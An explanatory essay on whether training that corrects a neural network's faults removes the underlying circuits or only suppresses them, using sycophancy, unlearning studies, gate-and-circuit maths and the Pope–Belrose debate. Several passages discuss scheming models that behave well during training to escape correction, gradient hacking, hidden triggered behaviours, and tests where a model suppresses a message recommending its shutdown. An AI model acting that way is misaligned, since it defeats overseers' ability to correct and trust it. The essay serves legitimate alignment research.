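# Is a tendency trained out of a neural network removed or only suppressed?

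## What do "tendency", "suppressed" and "removed" mean for a neural network?

AI developers often find that a model does something they didn't want, such as flattering its users or cheating on a test. They usually train it further to favour better behaviour, and the fault often stops appearing. The training may have destroyed the mechanism inside the model that produced the fault, or it may have left that mechanism in place and added something that blocks it.

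### Networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values, called weights, which set the strength of the connections between simple units (often called neurons). A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through layers of these units, and outputs a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The weights determine the function, so two copies of a network with identical weights will give identical probabilities for the same input. If a network responds differently to the same input after training, some of its weights must have changed, so asking what training did to a fault means asking what it did to the weights.

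A neural network gets its weights, the strengths of its connections, through training rather than from a programmer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the model works through examples, and an algorithm adjusts these strengths when it makes mistakes. The standard algorithm, gradient descent, changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error, in proportion to that weight's effect on the error. The first stage, pre-training, is very expensive and uses billions or trillions of examples to give the model its broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains the network further on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples contain the answers the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a score rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. Developers use both methods to correct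 faults.

Researchers who study the inside of a trained network look for circuits, which are groups of weights and units that together carry out one identifiable computation. "The machinery behind a behaviour" means the circuits that produce it, so far as anyone can separate them from the rest of the network. Often they can be separated only partly, because the parts of a network aren't labelled by behaviour and the same weights may take part in many computations.

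Accidental faults are hard to study because nobody knows exactly when they began or what caused them. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault, so that they can test remedies on it. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to cheat on multiple-choice questions. When a question includes a planted hint, such as a claim that an expert endorsed option E, the model picks E even though E is wrong. Without a hint, it answers normally. The hint is a trigger, a feature of the input that brings out behaviour the model does not otherwise show.

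### A rate over a range of inputs

A tendency is how often a network produces a given kind of behaviour over a stated range of inputs. Leaving out the range causes a good deal of confusion.

Imagine a shop whose chat model is rude only to customers who type in capital letters. One tester sends it 1,000 ordinary messages and gets no rude replies. Another sends 1,000 messages in capitals and gets 640 rude replies. Whether the model is rude depends on which messages count. If one customer in a hundred types in capitals, the overall rate of rude replies is 0.64%. If half the messages in a test set are in capitals, the rate is 32%, even though the network's weights are the same. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) criticize the usual way of measuring tendencies, which they call "propensities", because a single summary score depends on the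 mixture of situations in the benchmark.

Even on ordinary messages, finding no rude replies in 1,000 independent trials lets the tester rule out only rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 rude replies in a million conversations.

Real evaluations can have a problem like the shop's. For *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues built 11 simulated situations in which a language model could act against its operators' wishes. In one, the model sorts a chief executive's messages, including one that recommends discontinuing the model, and the researchers checked whether that message reached the executive. Their first versions of the tests typically produced no bad behaviour, so they had to rework the situations to get any. They then varied 12 features of each situation and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. The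 features that most changed the rate of bad behaviour included instructions to pursue a goal and conflicts between the model's goal and the humans'. The first results were therefore accurate for the original situations but predicted behaviour in similar ones poorly.

Järviniemi and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, which is reading too much into one shocking transcript. A sufficiently well-crafted situation might push a model into almost any behaviour, in which case the transcript may show only that the model is easy to manipulate. This matters for any claim that training has failed to remove a fault, because testers who search long enough for an input that brings the fault out may find one even in a network that never had the fault in any interesting sense.

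A tendency also differs from a capability, which is what a network can do when someone prompts or trains it to. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally describe the difference as what a system can do versus what it tends to do. A model that can write insults for a novel's villain may have no tendency to insult anyone, and training that stops it from insulting users will normally leave that ability intact. A surviving capability, such as being able to produce flattery on request, is therefore weak evidence of a hidden tendency.

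A behaviour can also disappear because the training has broken something. He and colleagues tried to stop their models cheating with gradient ascent, which is roughly training in reverse and raises the error on the unwanted examples. They measured how often a model answered a question correctly without a hint but gave the planted wrong answer with one. In a model built on the small Qwen3-4B, that rate fell from 71.9% to 0.6%. But the treated model answered only 0.7% of all the hinted questions correctly, against 42.9% for the original model before it was trained to cheat. On questions it could otherwise answer, it gave neither the planted answer nor the right one. The model had lost both its tendency to follow hints and its ability to handle questions that contained one.

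### Three things that "gone" can mean

Flattery is a useful example because it is common and fairly well studied. Its technical name is sycophancy, which Bengio and colleagues define as a tendency to flatter or validate users even when that means giving inaccurate or harmful information. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) describes the typical pattern, in which a model answers a question correctly when the user gives no opinion but shifts toward the user's preferred option when the user states one first. Suppose a company trains this tendency out of its model and announces that the flattery is gone.

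A company that says it has removed sycophancy from a model may mean that nobody sees it any more. Testers put thousands of questions to the model, each with a mistaken opinion attached, and the model gives the right answer every time. This result covers only the inputs the testers tried, and more than one change inside the network could explain it. The model may no longer lean toward what users hope to hear, or it may have learned only to resist sentences beginning "I think the answer is" and would still overpraise a bad poem if its author asked for a mark out of ten. Järviniemi and colleagues give a more serious example of the same ambiguity. A model that interferes with its own shutdown less often than other models may have a weaker tendency to preserve itself, or a weaker tendency to meddle with any procedure that humans have set up. The shutdown tests might not distinguish these explanations,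 yet they predict different behaviour when a threat to the model looks nothing like a shutdown.

A stronger claim is that the computation behind the tendency is gone. Something in the flattering network had to detect what the user wanted to hear and move the answer toward it, and the company may mean that this no longer happens. Checking would require looking inside the network, for example with a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) applied probes to the language models Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2. In Gemma-3, only a small subset of the attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another), mostly in the middle layers, held information that separates flattering outputs from honest ones.

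A probe that still works after the corrective training would not settle whether the tendency had been removed or only suppressed. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points out that a representation can predict a behaviour without helping to cause it. An honest model, for example, presumably has to represent the user's opinion in order to disagree with it tactfully. The paper therefore goes beyond probing by identifying weights that support sycophantic answers, setting them to zero and examining what else changes. It concludes that sycophancy relies on some of the same weights as in-context updating, the useful ability to revise an answer based on the prompt. If that is right, a model that was no longer sycophantic would still need many of those weights, so we should not expect training to remove them all.

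The strongest claim the company could be making is that its model is now no different, in this respect, from a control model, a network trained in the same way that never acquired the tendency to flatter. Meeting this standard takes more than the absence of a working circuit. Suppose the training cut the link between the part that registers the user's hopes and the part that composes the answer, but left both parts intact. The model wouldn't flatter, and an inspection would find no computation that turns the user's opinions into agreement. Yet it might still learn to flatter more easily than the control model, needing only fifty flattering examples to reconnect the parts where the control would need five thousand. (These numbers are invented, but experiments can measure such differences.)

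Comparing a treated model with a control model can also be a more lenient test of removal than requiring the behaviour to fall to zero. Before He and colleagues trained their larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, to cheat, it already followed planted hints on 26.1% of the questions it could otherwise answer. Training it to cheat raised the figure to 70.3%, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning then cut it to 5.9%. If "gone" means "as if the model had never been trained to cheat", we should expect a rate near the original 26%, and the much lower rate suggests that the corrective training added a resistance of its own. The percentages don't show whether it also undid the changes that the training to cheat had made inside the network.

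Researchers draw similar distinctions in work on unlearning, which is training or editing meant to make a network lose specified data, knowledge or behaviour. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish behavioural suppression from weakened internal representations and from true forgetting, in which the network is equivalent to one trained from scratch without the material. They conclude that none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort methods by whether they are intended to remove the knowledge or only to control the output. Both surveys deal mainly with knowledge, such as private facts or hazardous biology, so their results may not apply to a habit like flattery.

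Researchers use these terms loosely. For example, He and colleagues call any deliberate lowering of a bad behaviour "suppression", regardless of what happened to the weights. Narrower definitions are more useful. A tendency is suppressed when the network does not show it on the inputs tested but the machinery that produced it is still largely in the weights. It is removed when the weights no longer hold it in any form that makes it easier to bring back than to train into a network that never had it. The model with the severed link and the fifty-example head start fits neither definition well, and many real networks may be like it.

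### Why the difference might matter

According to Bengio and colleagues, developers typically alternate between corrective training and testing until the results show that a model meets the desired specifications. This is sensible, but a model would pass the tests whether its fault had been removed or only suppressed well.

A model could come out of training with a fault that is hidden rather than removed, even if it has no plan to hide it. Training adjusts weights to reduce the error on the examples it uses, and adding a check that blocks the fault on those examples may reduce the error just as well as dismantling the fault. A familiar worry in AI safety is that a model will pass tests by scheming, which means recognising that it is being evaluated and behaving well to escape correction. Present systems may be too weak to do this reliably, but a clean test result still wouldn't show that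 the fault is gone.

If training usually suppresses faults rather than removing them, a long record of successfully corrected models would be much less reassuring than it looks, because it would show only that developers are good at making faults disappear from the situations they test. Stronger systems will presumably work on longer tasks and in less familiar situations, and developers or customers will often train them further after the correction, so the conditions that kept a fault suppressed in a weaker system might not hold. He and colleagues treat whether a fix will survive the next round of training as a practical question for any developer who has just corrected a model.

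All of this is so far only a possibility. Corrective training may actually remove faults, in which case the good record of weaker systems is some evidence about stronger ones. A suppressed fault may also do no harm if no realistic input or later training ever brings it out.

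## Does gradient descent rewrite the computation behind a behaviour, as natural selection cannot?

The best-known argument that corrective training takes faults apart rather than covering them up comes from "AI is easy to control", a late 2023 essay by the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose. They imagined an AI that secretly plans to kill its user. Further training will make this less likely, they wrote, because "the neural circuitry needed to make the secret murder plot can be dismantled" and rebuilt into circuits that improve the AI's performance. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes picked out that sentence in a reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023). If the claim also holds for ordinary faults, corrected models deserve a good deal of trust.

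### The argument step by step

The passage is short but it rests on several premises, which are easier to judge when written out:

1. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once, each according to its effect on the error.
2. A plan, or any other tendency, needs machinery, and in a neural network that machinery consists of weights.
3. Machinery for harmful behaviour either raises the error or takes up weights that could be lowering it.
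4. Training therefore changes those weights, and keeps changing them until the machinery is gone.

Hardly anyone disputes that the gradient covers every weight, or that a tendency has to be stored in the weights. People disagree about whether the computation behind a harmful tendency always affects the training error and, when it does, how the resulting weight changes alter that computation.

Pope and Belrose also call neural networks "white boxes". Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, objected that having a network's weights is very different from understanding them. Pope replied that he and Belrose had meant something else, namely that an optimiser controls a system better if it uses the weights directly than if it can only try things and watch the results, even when the person running it has no idea how the system works inside. He's right about that, but it also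 means that a developer can correct a fault without learning which of several possible changes inside the network corrected it.

A "gradient hacker" is an imagined part of a network that influences training to protect itself or spread its own aims. In Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that one could hardly survive ordinary gradient descent. It couldn't shield any of its weights, because training adjusts all of them at once. Helping now wouldn't protect it when it did harm later, because each update depends only on the current error. It also couldn't protect a crucial weight by making the network fail badly if training altered it. Gradient descent takes account only of the effect of tiny changes, so it would trigger the failure and then train away the damage.

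The essay contrasts gradient descent with genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection by making varied copies of a program and keeping the ones that do better. Genetic algorithms accept any change that lowers the total error, so a harmful part can survive if it comes with a helpful one. Gradient descent adjusts the two parts separately.

Pope (2023) makes a related point about biology in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which argues against a different claim, that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable in the way humans did. An animal's brain makes a huge number of small adjustments over its life. Pope roughly estimates 1.2 billion for a human generation, assuming two a second for 20 years. When the animal dies, that learning is lost unless culture passes some of it on, because evolution can pass on only changes in the genes. If a wolf cub learns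 to steal food, natural selection can't undo the lesson in the cub's brain and can only affect how many cubs that wolf leaves behind. Gradient descent can change the particular weights that a bad behaviour depends on, thousands of times in a single training run.

### Secret desires

Byrnes objects that people can secretly want something for years without acting on it, and the desire persists through millions of other thoughts. So the argument must fail for human brains. Byrnes guesses that this is because the brain edits desires mainly by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts a prediction of future reward using later predictions and rewards. He considers this much cruder than gradient descent. His main concern is future AI that works more like a brain. If powerful AI is trained much as today's language models are, he says, many of the optimistic claims seem plausible to him, as do many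 pessimistic ones.

In the comments on Byrnes's post, Belrose denied that the argument depends on AI resembling a language model. She said it holds in a very wide range of cases, so long as developers align the system by optimising its weights directly. She also asked why anyone would expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire.

Her question has a fairly good answer, but it weakens her own position. A desire that never affects what a person does never affects what rewards the person gets, so the rewards can't correct it. The same could be true of a neural network. A scheming model that behaved well throughout training would make no errors that the gradient could trace back to its real goal.

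Pope and Belrose can still argue that a secret plan would use weights that could be doing something useful, so training should tend to repurpose them. Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, agreed with part of this in the same comments. He thought that gradient-based training probably makes it harder for a network to keep any thinking that doesn't directly help it score well. But he didn't consider this strong evidence against a model that plays along during training and pursues other goals afterwards, because he didn't have enough confidence in anyone's understanding of what networks tend to learn. The argument also doesn't include an estimate of how strong this pressure is, and a very large network might be able to keep a small amount of unneeded computation with almost no loss in performance.

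Most faults, unlike a secret plan, show in the model's output. A model that flatters its users, for example, gets a lower training score each time it does so. It doesn't follow that training removes the tendency to flatter, even though this should be the easiest case for those who think it does.

The Conjecture essay lists several things gradient descent does at once when a harmful part of a network is corrupting another part. It breaks up the harmful part's internal representations, disturbs its inputs, weakens its connection to the second part, makes the second part less sensitive to what it receives, and reduces the second part's influence on the final output. But only the changes inside the harmful part dismantle it, and the rest just disconnect it. Once it is disconnected, changing a weight inside it no longer changes the error, so the gradient there is zero and whatever is left of it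 stays. What remains depends on whether training finishes dismantling or disconnecting it first.

### A gate and a circuit

The following example uses invented numbers and about the smallest network in which a fault can be either dismantled or disconnected.

The network has two weights, a and b, and its output is y = a·b. Here b represents the strength of a circuit that produces some fault, and a represents a gate that lets the circuit's result through. The output y is how strongly the fault shows. Training pushes y towards a target T by reducing half the squared error, ½(y − T)². The developer sets T = 0 to correct the fault.

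Real training moves in small steps, but the mathematics is simpler if the steps are infinitely small, which mathematicians call gradient flow. The two weights then change at these rates:

da/dt = −(y − T)·b

db/dt = −(y − T)·a

The rate for each weight contains the other weight. Opening the gate slightly makes a big difference if there is a strong circuit behind it, and strengthening the circuit makes little difference if the gate is nearly shut. Now multiply the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b, and subtract:

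d(a² − b²)/dt = −2(y − T)·ab + 2(y − T)·ab = 0

So a² − b² stays constant throughout training, whatever the target is. A rule like this is called a conservation law. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, trace such laws in neural networks back to 2014 work by Saxe and colleagues on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. For layers of any size, the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives the law as W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ = constant, where W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights in two neighbouring layers and ᵀ means swapping a table's rows and columns. When each layer has a single weight, this is the difference of the two squares.

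Two hypothetical networks show the fault equally strongly, with y = 0.2. The lopsided network has a = 0.1 and b = 2, and the balanced network has a = b = 0.447. Gradient descent then moves y towards zero in both.

In the lopsided network, a² − b² is 0.01 − 4 = −3.99 and must stay there. As y approaches zero, a approaches zero and b approaches √3.99, about 1.9975, so the gate closes while the circuit keeps 99.9% of its strength. In the balanced network, a² − b² is zero, so the two weights must stay equal and shrink together.

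Now stop each network at y = 0.01 and retrain it towards the old value of 0.2. To find how fast the fault returns, combine the two rates of change:

dy/dt = a·(db/dt) + b·(da/dt) = (T − y)(a² + b²)

Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b², this becomes

dy/dt = (T − y)·√(c² + 4y²), where c = a² − b².

In the lopsided network c is −3.99 and y is small, so the square root stays close to 3.99. Going from 0.01 to 0.16 takes about ln(0.19/0.04)/3.99, or 0.39 units of time. In the balanced network c is zero and the square root is just 2y, so the fault returns slowly while y is small. The time for the same rise is the integral of 1/[2y(0.2 − y)] from 0.01 to 0.16, which is 2.5·ln 76, or about 10.8 units.

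| | Lopsided network | Balanced network |
|---|---|---|
| Gate and circuit at the start | 0.1 and 2 | 0.447 and 0.447 |
| Time to bring y from 0.2 to 0.01 | 0.75 | 47.5 |
| Gate and circuit at y = 0.01 | 0.005 and 1.9975 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| Time to bring y back to 0.16 | 0.39 | 10.8 |

With a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 training steps, so the fault takes about 39 steps to return in the lopsided network and 1,080 in the balanced one. But a tester who looked only at the output would find y = 0.01 in both.

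The balanced network also has the same weights as a possible control model, one that started with a = b = 0.1 and never had the fault. By that standard, training has removed the fault from the balanced network and only suppressed it in the lopsided one.

In this example, the gradient does reach the circuit from the start of training, as the optimists assume. But at the start the gate changes at 0.4 per unit of time and the circuit at only 0.02, because when a strong circuit sits behind a nearly closed gate, a small change to the gate reduces the error more than an equal change to the circuit. Training adjusts each weight according to its current effect on the error, so the circuit's share of the change shrinks further as the gate closes, and the circuit survives.

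Training can also remove the circuit and leave the gate open, as it would if the starting values were a = 2 and b = 0.1. The example also suggests, though it can't prove, that developers should be wary of a fault that disappears very quickly. The lopsided network takes 0.75 units of time to correct and the balanced one takes 47.5, so a developer who stopped training as soon as the tests looked good would be more likely to have a closed gate.

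Nguyen and Montúfar work out complete sets of conservation laws for multi-head attention, a standard component of language models, so such laws aren't confined to toy examples. But they are exact only under gradient flow. Training in separate steps of size η multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(y − T)² at each step, which for a step size of 0.01 and an error of 0.2 is a change of four parts in a million. Momentum, a common technique that carries part of each step over into the next, makes more of a difference. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) finds that the conserved quantity then involves the speeds of the weights and the time elapsed, and *Noether* (2021) likewise derives a different quantity for an accelerated form of gradient descent.

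Developers of language models also tend to use optimisers such as Adam, which rescales the steps so that weights with small gradients move at closer to the same speed as the others. In the extreme case, where every weight moves equally fast, the gate in the lopsided network would reach zero when the circuit had fallen from 2 to 1.9. The exact law no longer holds, but the circuit keeps 95% of its strength. Gradient descent can therefore remove a behaviour completely while leaving the circuit behind it nearly unchanged. We can't infer from this example how often that happens in practice, because a large network has many gates and circuits that interact.

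### Weight decay

Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks each weight a little at every step whether or not it affects the error. This gives the optimists some help. With weight decay at rate λ, the circuit in the example changes at the rate

db/dt = −(y − T)·a − λb

Once the gate has closed, the first term is practically zero and b shrinks exponentially, halving every ln 2/λ units of time, or about 69 units if λ is 0.01. At that rate, the circuit in the lopsided network would need about 300 units to fall from 2 to 0.1, the strength of the circuit in the balanced network after correction. Relearning gets slower as b shrinks, at first by a factor of about four for each halving. So suppression gradually turns into removal if training goes on long enough.

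Weight decay may take far longer to erase unused weights than developers usually spend on correcting a fault. In a common form of weight decay, each step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay rate. If a fine-tuning run uses a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay rate of 0.1, each step shrinks the weights by one part in a million, and halving an unused weight takes about 693,000 steps. A run of 5,000 steps would shrink it by half of one percent. With a learning rate of 0.0003, which is more typical of pre-training, the half-life drops to about 23,000 steps. Weight decay could therefore erase a fault that training suppressed early in a long run, but it would barely affect one that a developer suppressed in a short run at the end.

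Weight decay also can't remove weights that have another use, because the error gradient pushes them back up whenever they shrink too far. If flattery shares weights with in-context updating, decay would remove only the weights that served flattery alone.

### Faults that training never reaches

Now suppose the fault appears only when the input contains a trigger, rather than on every training input, and no training example contains the trigger. The gate is open when the trigger is present and shut when it isn't, so it multiplies the circuit's output by zero on every training example. A small change in b then makes no difference to the error, so the gradient on b is exactly zero. Even over a billion such examples, the error would never change the circuit.

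Networks commonly contain units that behave this way. The simplest kind outputs zero whenever its total input falls below a threshold, and while it is off, the weights leading into it get no gradient through it. Pope and Belrose's point about wasted capacity doesn't help much here, because a circuit that is completely off also gives no signal that its weights could be put to better use. A secret plan running in the background of every conversation would produce some activity for training to act on, but a habit that lies dormant until someone types a particular phrase need not produce any before then. Conjecture's essay similarly says that a harmful part might last through an entire training run if it is in a very flat region, where changing the weights scarcely changes the error.

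In practice, gradient descent may still change dormant circuits. Many current networks use smooth units that never turn off completely, and a dormant circuit may share weights with active ones. One commenter on Soares's post pointed to catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on a new task ruins its performance on an old one. The commenter argued that evolution removes useless junk slowly, while gradient descent removes it so readily that researchers treat this as a problem. Catastrophic forgetting does show that training can ruin abilities that aren't being used, but this is a side effect of changing weights for other purposes, so a developer can't rely on it to remove a particular fault. The lost ability may also be suppressed rather than removed, which relearning experiments could test.

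Reinforcement learning can also miss rare behaviours, because it corrects only what the model does during training. Suppose a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each reply, and the developer samples 100,000 replies. The chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 10%, so about nine times out of ten there is no example to penalise. If the deployed model then gives ten million replies, the behaviour would appear about ten times.

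More samples have limited benefit because training reduces a fault more slowly as the fault gets rarer. Suppose a model gives a bad reply with probability p and a good one otherwise, the bad reply scores one point less, and a single parameter sets the odds between the two. The average gradient on that parameter is then p(1 − p) in size, which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.000001 at one in a million. Halving the rate of bad replies takes about 100 units of time starting from 1%, and about a million starting from one in a million. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a fault very rare without ever coming close to eliminating it.

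Supervised fine-tuning can make a bad reply less likely without sampling it. Raising the probability of the right next word automatically lowers the probability of the others. But training pushes each of those words down in proportion to its probability, so very rare errors still get very little correction.

Pope partly answers this. He expects the first-order effect of training a model to act a certain way in certain circumstances to be that it acts similarly in similar circumstances. If a rare insult and a common one come from the same circuit, then penalising the common one should weaken both. This is surely true of many behaviours, and it is why developers can correct a model without showing it every possible mistake. But the argument doesn't apply when the rare behaviour has its own circuit, or when training fixes the common cases by adding a gate that responds only to them.

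The Conjecture essay limits its argument to supervised learning on data that the model can't influence. In reinforcement learning, a model's outputs help determine what it trains on next, and Millidge accepts that this gives a gradient hacker another way to operate. This exception is significant because developers use reinforcement learning for much of their corrective training.

### Is natural selection really so different?

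Optimists argue that natural selection keeps or discards whole organisms, with their good and bad features together, whereas gradient descent changes the parts of a network. This is roughly right about a single generation. Over many generations, however, sexual reproduction shuffles genes into new combinations, so a harmful gene ends up in many different animals and selection can remove it, though very slowly, while keeping the other genes.

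Natural selection can also suppress a trait without removing the gene behind it. A gene does nothing unless other stretches of DNA switch it on, and a mutation in one of those stretches can silence the gene while leaving its instructions intact. Random mutations then build up in the silent gene, because an animal with a damaged copy is no worse off than one with a working copy.

The biologists Marshall, Raff and Raff (1994), in *Dollo's Law and the Death and Resurrection of Genes*, estimated how long a silent gene stays usable. They found a significant chance that a gene could be switched back on and still work after roughly half a million to six million years of silence. After more than ten million years, it is effectively unusable unless something else has kept it in working order. A visible trace of an old gene therefore doesn't always mean that the trait is recoverable. Humans, for example,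 carry a recognisable remnant of the gene that most mammals use to make vitamin C, but it is broken, and switching it on would do nothing.

The exception for genes with another use helps to explain atavisms, which are ancestral traits that reappear in an occasional individual. A few whales grow small hind legs, although their ancestors lost theirs more than thirty million years ago. Whales still need many of the leg-building genes to grow flippers. Flattery might similarly survive in a language model if it shares weights with abilities that training preserves.

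Gradient descent is worse than natural selection at removing machinery that is not in use, which is one reason to doubt that training removes a tendency. Mutation damages genes whether or not the animal is using them, so a trait that natural selection has switched off will eventually decay. The error gradient doesn't change an inactive circuit, so the circuit could last indefinitely unless weight decay or interference from other training wears it down. Gradient descent is still much faster and more precise than evolution at changing active machinery.

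Selective breeding is in some ways a better analogy for training than natural selection, because breeders decide which animals reproduce and what conditions they live in, much as developers choose a model's training data and rewards. Nobody planned what natural selection would make humans want, so how humans turned out may be a poor guide to how trained models will. Thousands of years of breeding succeeded in making dogs much safer around people than wolves are. Soares, however, imagined people who breed squirrels to reproduce well and are reassured that none of them has invented birth control. He argued that the squirrels' good record is weak evidence of what much cleverer squirrels would do.

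Breeding can also suppress a trait without removing it. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin described crossing white fantail pigeons with black barbs. When he crossed the offspring with each other, one of the grandchildren was blue with black bars on its wings, like the wild rock pigeon from which both breeds descend. Neither breed showed the wild colouring, but between them they still had what was needed to produce it.

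None of this shows what happens in a neural network, because breeding still selects whole animals. The optimists could reasonably say that gradient descent would have changed the pigeons more thoroughly. But Pope himself wrote, in his reply to Soares, that something happening in evolution is no valid basis for inferring that it happens in machine learning, since the causes are so different. If he's right, evolution's failure to rewrite a particular brain is no evidence that gradient descent succeeds in rewriting a particular circuit. Evidence for that has to come from how gradient descent works.

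### How far the argument goes

Given how gradient descent works, a harmful circuit that is active on the training examples and raises the error has no good way to block or limit the changes that supervised training makes to it. It therefore seems unlikely that part of a network could resist this kind of correction, except through the loopholes that the Conjecture essay lists. Training also tends to put weights to use, which should make it harder for a network to keep complex circuits that don't improve its score.

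The word "dismantled" is too strong. In the two-weight network, the error is zero if either the gate or the circuit is zero, and gradient descent moves toward whichever solution is closer to its starting point. Pope and Belrose don't show that the closer solution is usually the one that removes the circuit. That depends on how strong the gates and circuits are before the correction, how long the training lasts, and whether the fault ever appears during it. These are facts about particular networks, which researchers can learn only by looking inside trained models and testing how easily the old behaviour comes back.

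## What remains inside a network after a behaviour is trained away?

Nobody can yet inspect a large language model and tell whether training has removed the mechanism behind a behaviour, but this is possible in a small enough network. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks because they could read what each network had learned directly from its weights.

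### Erasing a clause from a two-layer network

Each of these networks receives a row of on/off switches and answers yes or no. With 16 switches, the rule might be to answer yes if all the switches are on in at least one of four groups of four, such as switches 6, 10, 11 and 15 or switches 0, 3, 7 and 9. Each group is called a clause, and Kodama and colleagues treat a clause as a stand-in for a concept that a developer might want a larger model to forget.

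A network that has learned such a rule contains "positive" neurons, which have large weights on the switches of one or more clauses and push the answer towards yes when a whole clause is on. It also contains "negative" neurons, which push the answer towards no when a few stray switches have set off a positive neuron. The clauses are visible in the first layer's table of weights.

The researchers erased clauses with three methods. Gradient ascent trains the network in reverse on examples of the target clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to be better at the clause, records how each weight changed, and subtracts those changes from the original. Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to reproduce the original's outputs on data that leaves out the target clause. The researchers tuned each method so that the network missed every example of the target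 clause while recognising as many examples of other clauses as possible.

All three methods appear to work to a tester who sees only the answers. Kodama and colleagues compared the networks' weights using cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. They then retrained the networks for up to 60 epochs, or passes through the training data, and counted how many each one needed to recognise 80% of the examples of the erased clause again.

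| | Gradient ascent | Task vector | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from original, positive neurons | 0.000 | 0.004 | 1.013 |
| Distance from original, negative neurons | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.989 |
| Median epochs to recover, training on the erased clause | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Runs with no recovery, training on other clauses only | 54% | 17% | 100% |
| Runs with no recovery, training on all clauses | 0% | 0% | 100% |

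A distance of 0.002 is an angle of less than four degrees, so the weights that encode the clause barely moved, even though gradient ascent made the network fail on every example of it. This result resembles that of the lopsided gate-and-circuit network.

The student's distance of about 1 is harder to interpret, because two networks can learn the same clauses in different neurons, and their weights will look unrelated unless someone matches up the neurons first. The student's training is better evidence that it lacks the clause, since it started from random weights and never saw an example. This makes it close to a control model. It took a median of 17 epochs to learn the clause, so a network that relearned it in 7 epochs after gradient ascent had a real head start.

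A network can recover an erased clause when it is trained only on the other clauses. This happened in 46% of the networks after gradient ascent and 83% after the task-vector method. The clauses in these runs had no switches in common, so the networks couldn't have learned from the training data which switches belonged to the erased clause, and that information must still have been in the weights.

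The 80% threshold counts only correct yes answers, so a network that had become more likely to answer yes to everything would also pass. However, the student had the same retraining and never passed, which is evidence against this explanation.

### The way back

Retraining might push the weights back in a particular direction, or it might move them at random, which could be enough to undo a slight erasure. To distinguish these possibilities, Kodama and colleagues measured how the erasure had moved the weights for each neuron and clause, then what fraction of the movement during retraining lay along the same line.

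A clause in these experiments has four to eight switches, so each movement is a vector in four to eight dimensions. If its direction were random, the average fraction along any given line would be about 0.42 in four dimensions and 0.29 in eight. For networks retrained on unrelated clauses, the averages were between 0.96 and 1.00. The fraction is the same whichever way the weights move along the line, but the clause came back, so they presumably moved backwards.

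The researchers attribute the recovery to the network encoding different clauses with some of the same features. Erasing one clause slightly disturbs the encoding of the others, and repairing the others repairs the erased one too. If so, networks should recover more often when clauses share switches, and they did. With shared switches, the proportion of networks that failed to recover fell from 54% to 17% for gradient ascent and from 17% to zero for the task-vector method.

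In these networks, further training on something else often brought the erased clause back. This counts against the hope that later training will gradually remove whatever a correction leaves behind. But the networks are tiny, and a clause is a piece of knowledge rather than a tendency.

### Knowledge that a language model no longer retrieves

Much of what a language model knows seems to sit in blocks of units called MLPs, one in each layer. Each unit in an MLP has a value vector, a fixed list of weights that pushes the model towards certain words. It also has a coefficient, which is how strongly the unit fires on the current input. The block's output is the sum

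m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

where each m is a coefficient and each v a value vector.

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, asked whether unlearning changes the value vectors, the coefficients or the attention heads. They made two models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, unlearn ten well-known concepts each. They then put parts of the original model back into the unlearned one, five layers at a time, and measured how far its output returned to the original, on a scale from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery).

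Restoring the value vectors did almost nothing, with scores below 0.001 in every layer. Restoring the coefficients and the attention heads' activity together raised the score above 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning left the knowledge in the value vectors and changed how the model retrieves it.

The first result is only weak evidence that the value vectors survived unlearning. If unlearning has turned the coefficients down, restoring the value vectors will have little effect whether or not they were damaged. The second result is stronger evidence. With the right coefficients and attention, the unlearned model's own value vectors produced nearly the original output, so they can't have changed much.

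But the restored activity comes from the original model, and in the late layers it may already contain most of the answer. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers brought the score to 0.8 or more. The experiment therefore shows that the last processing steps still work, but not that the unlearned model could still find the fact by itself.

Hong and colleagues also found that the more completely fine-tuning suppressed the target knowledge, the worse the models did on unrelated questions. A change in how the models retrieve facts would explain this if it affects more facts than the developer intended. MEMIT, a method that edits selected MLP weights, reduced performance on unrelated questions less.

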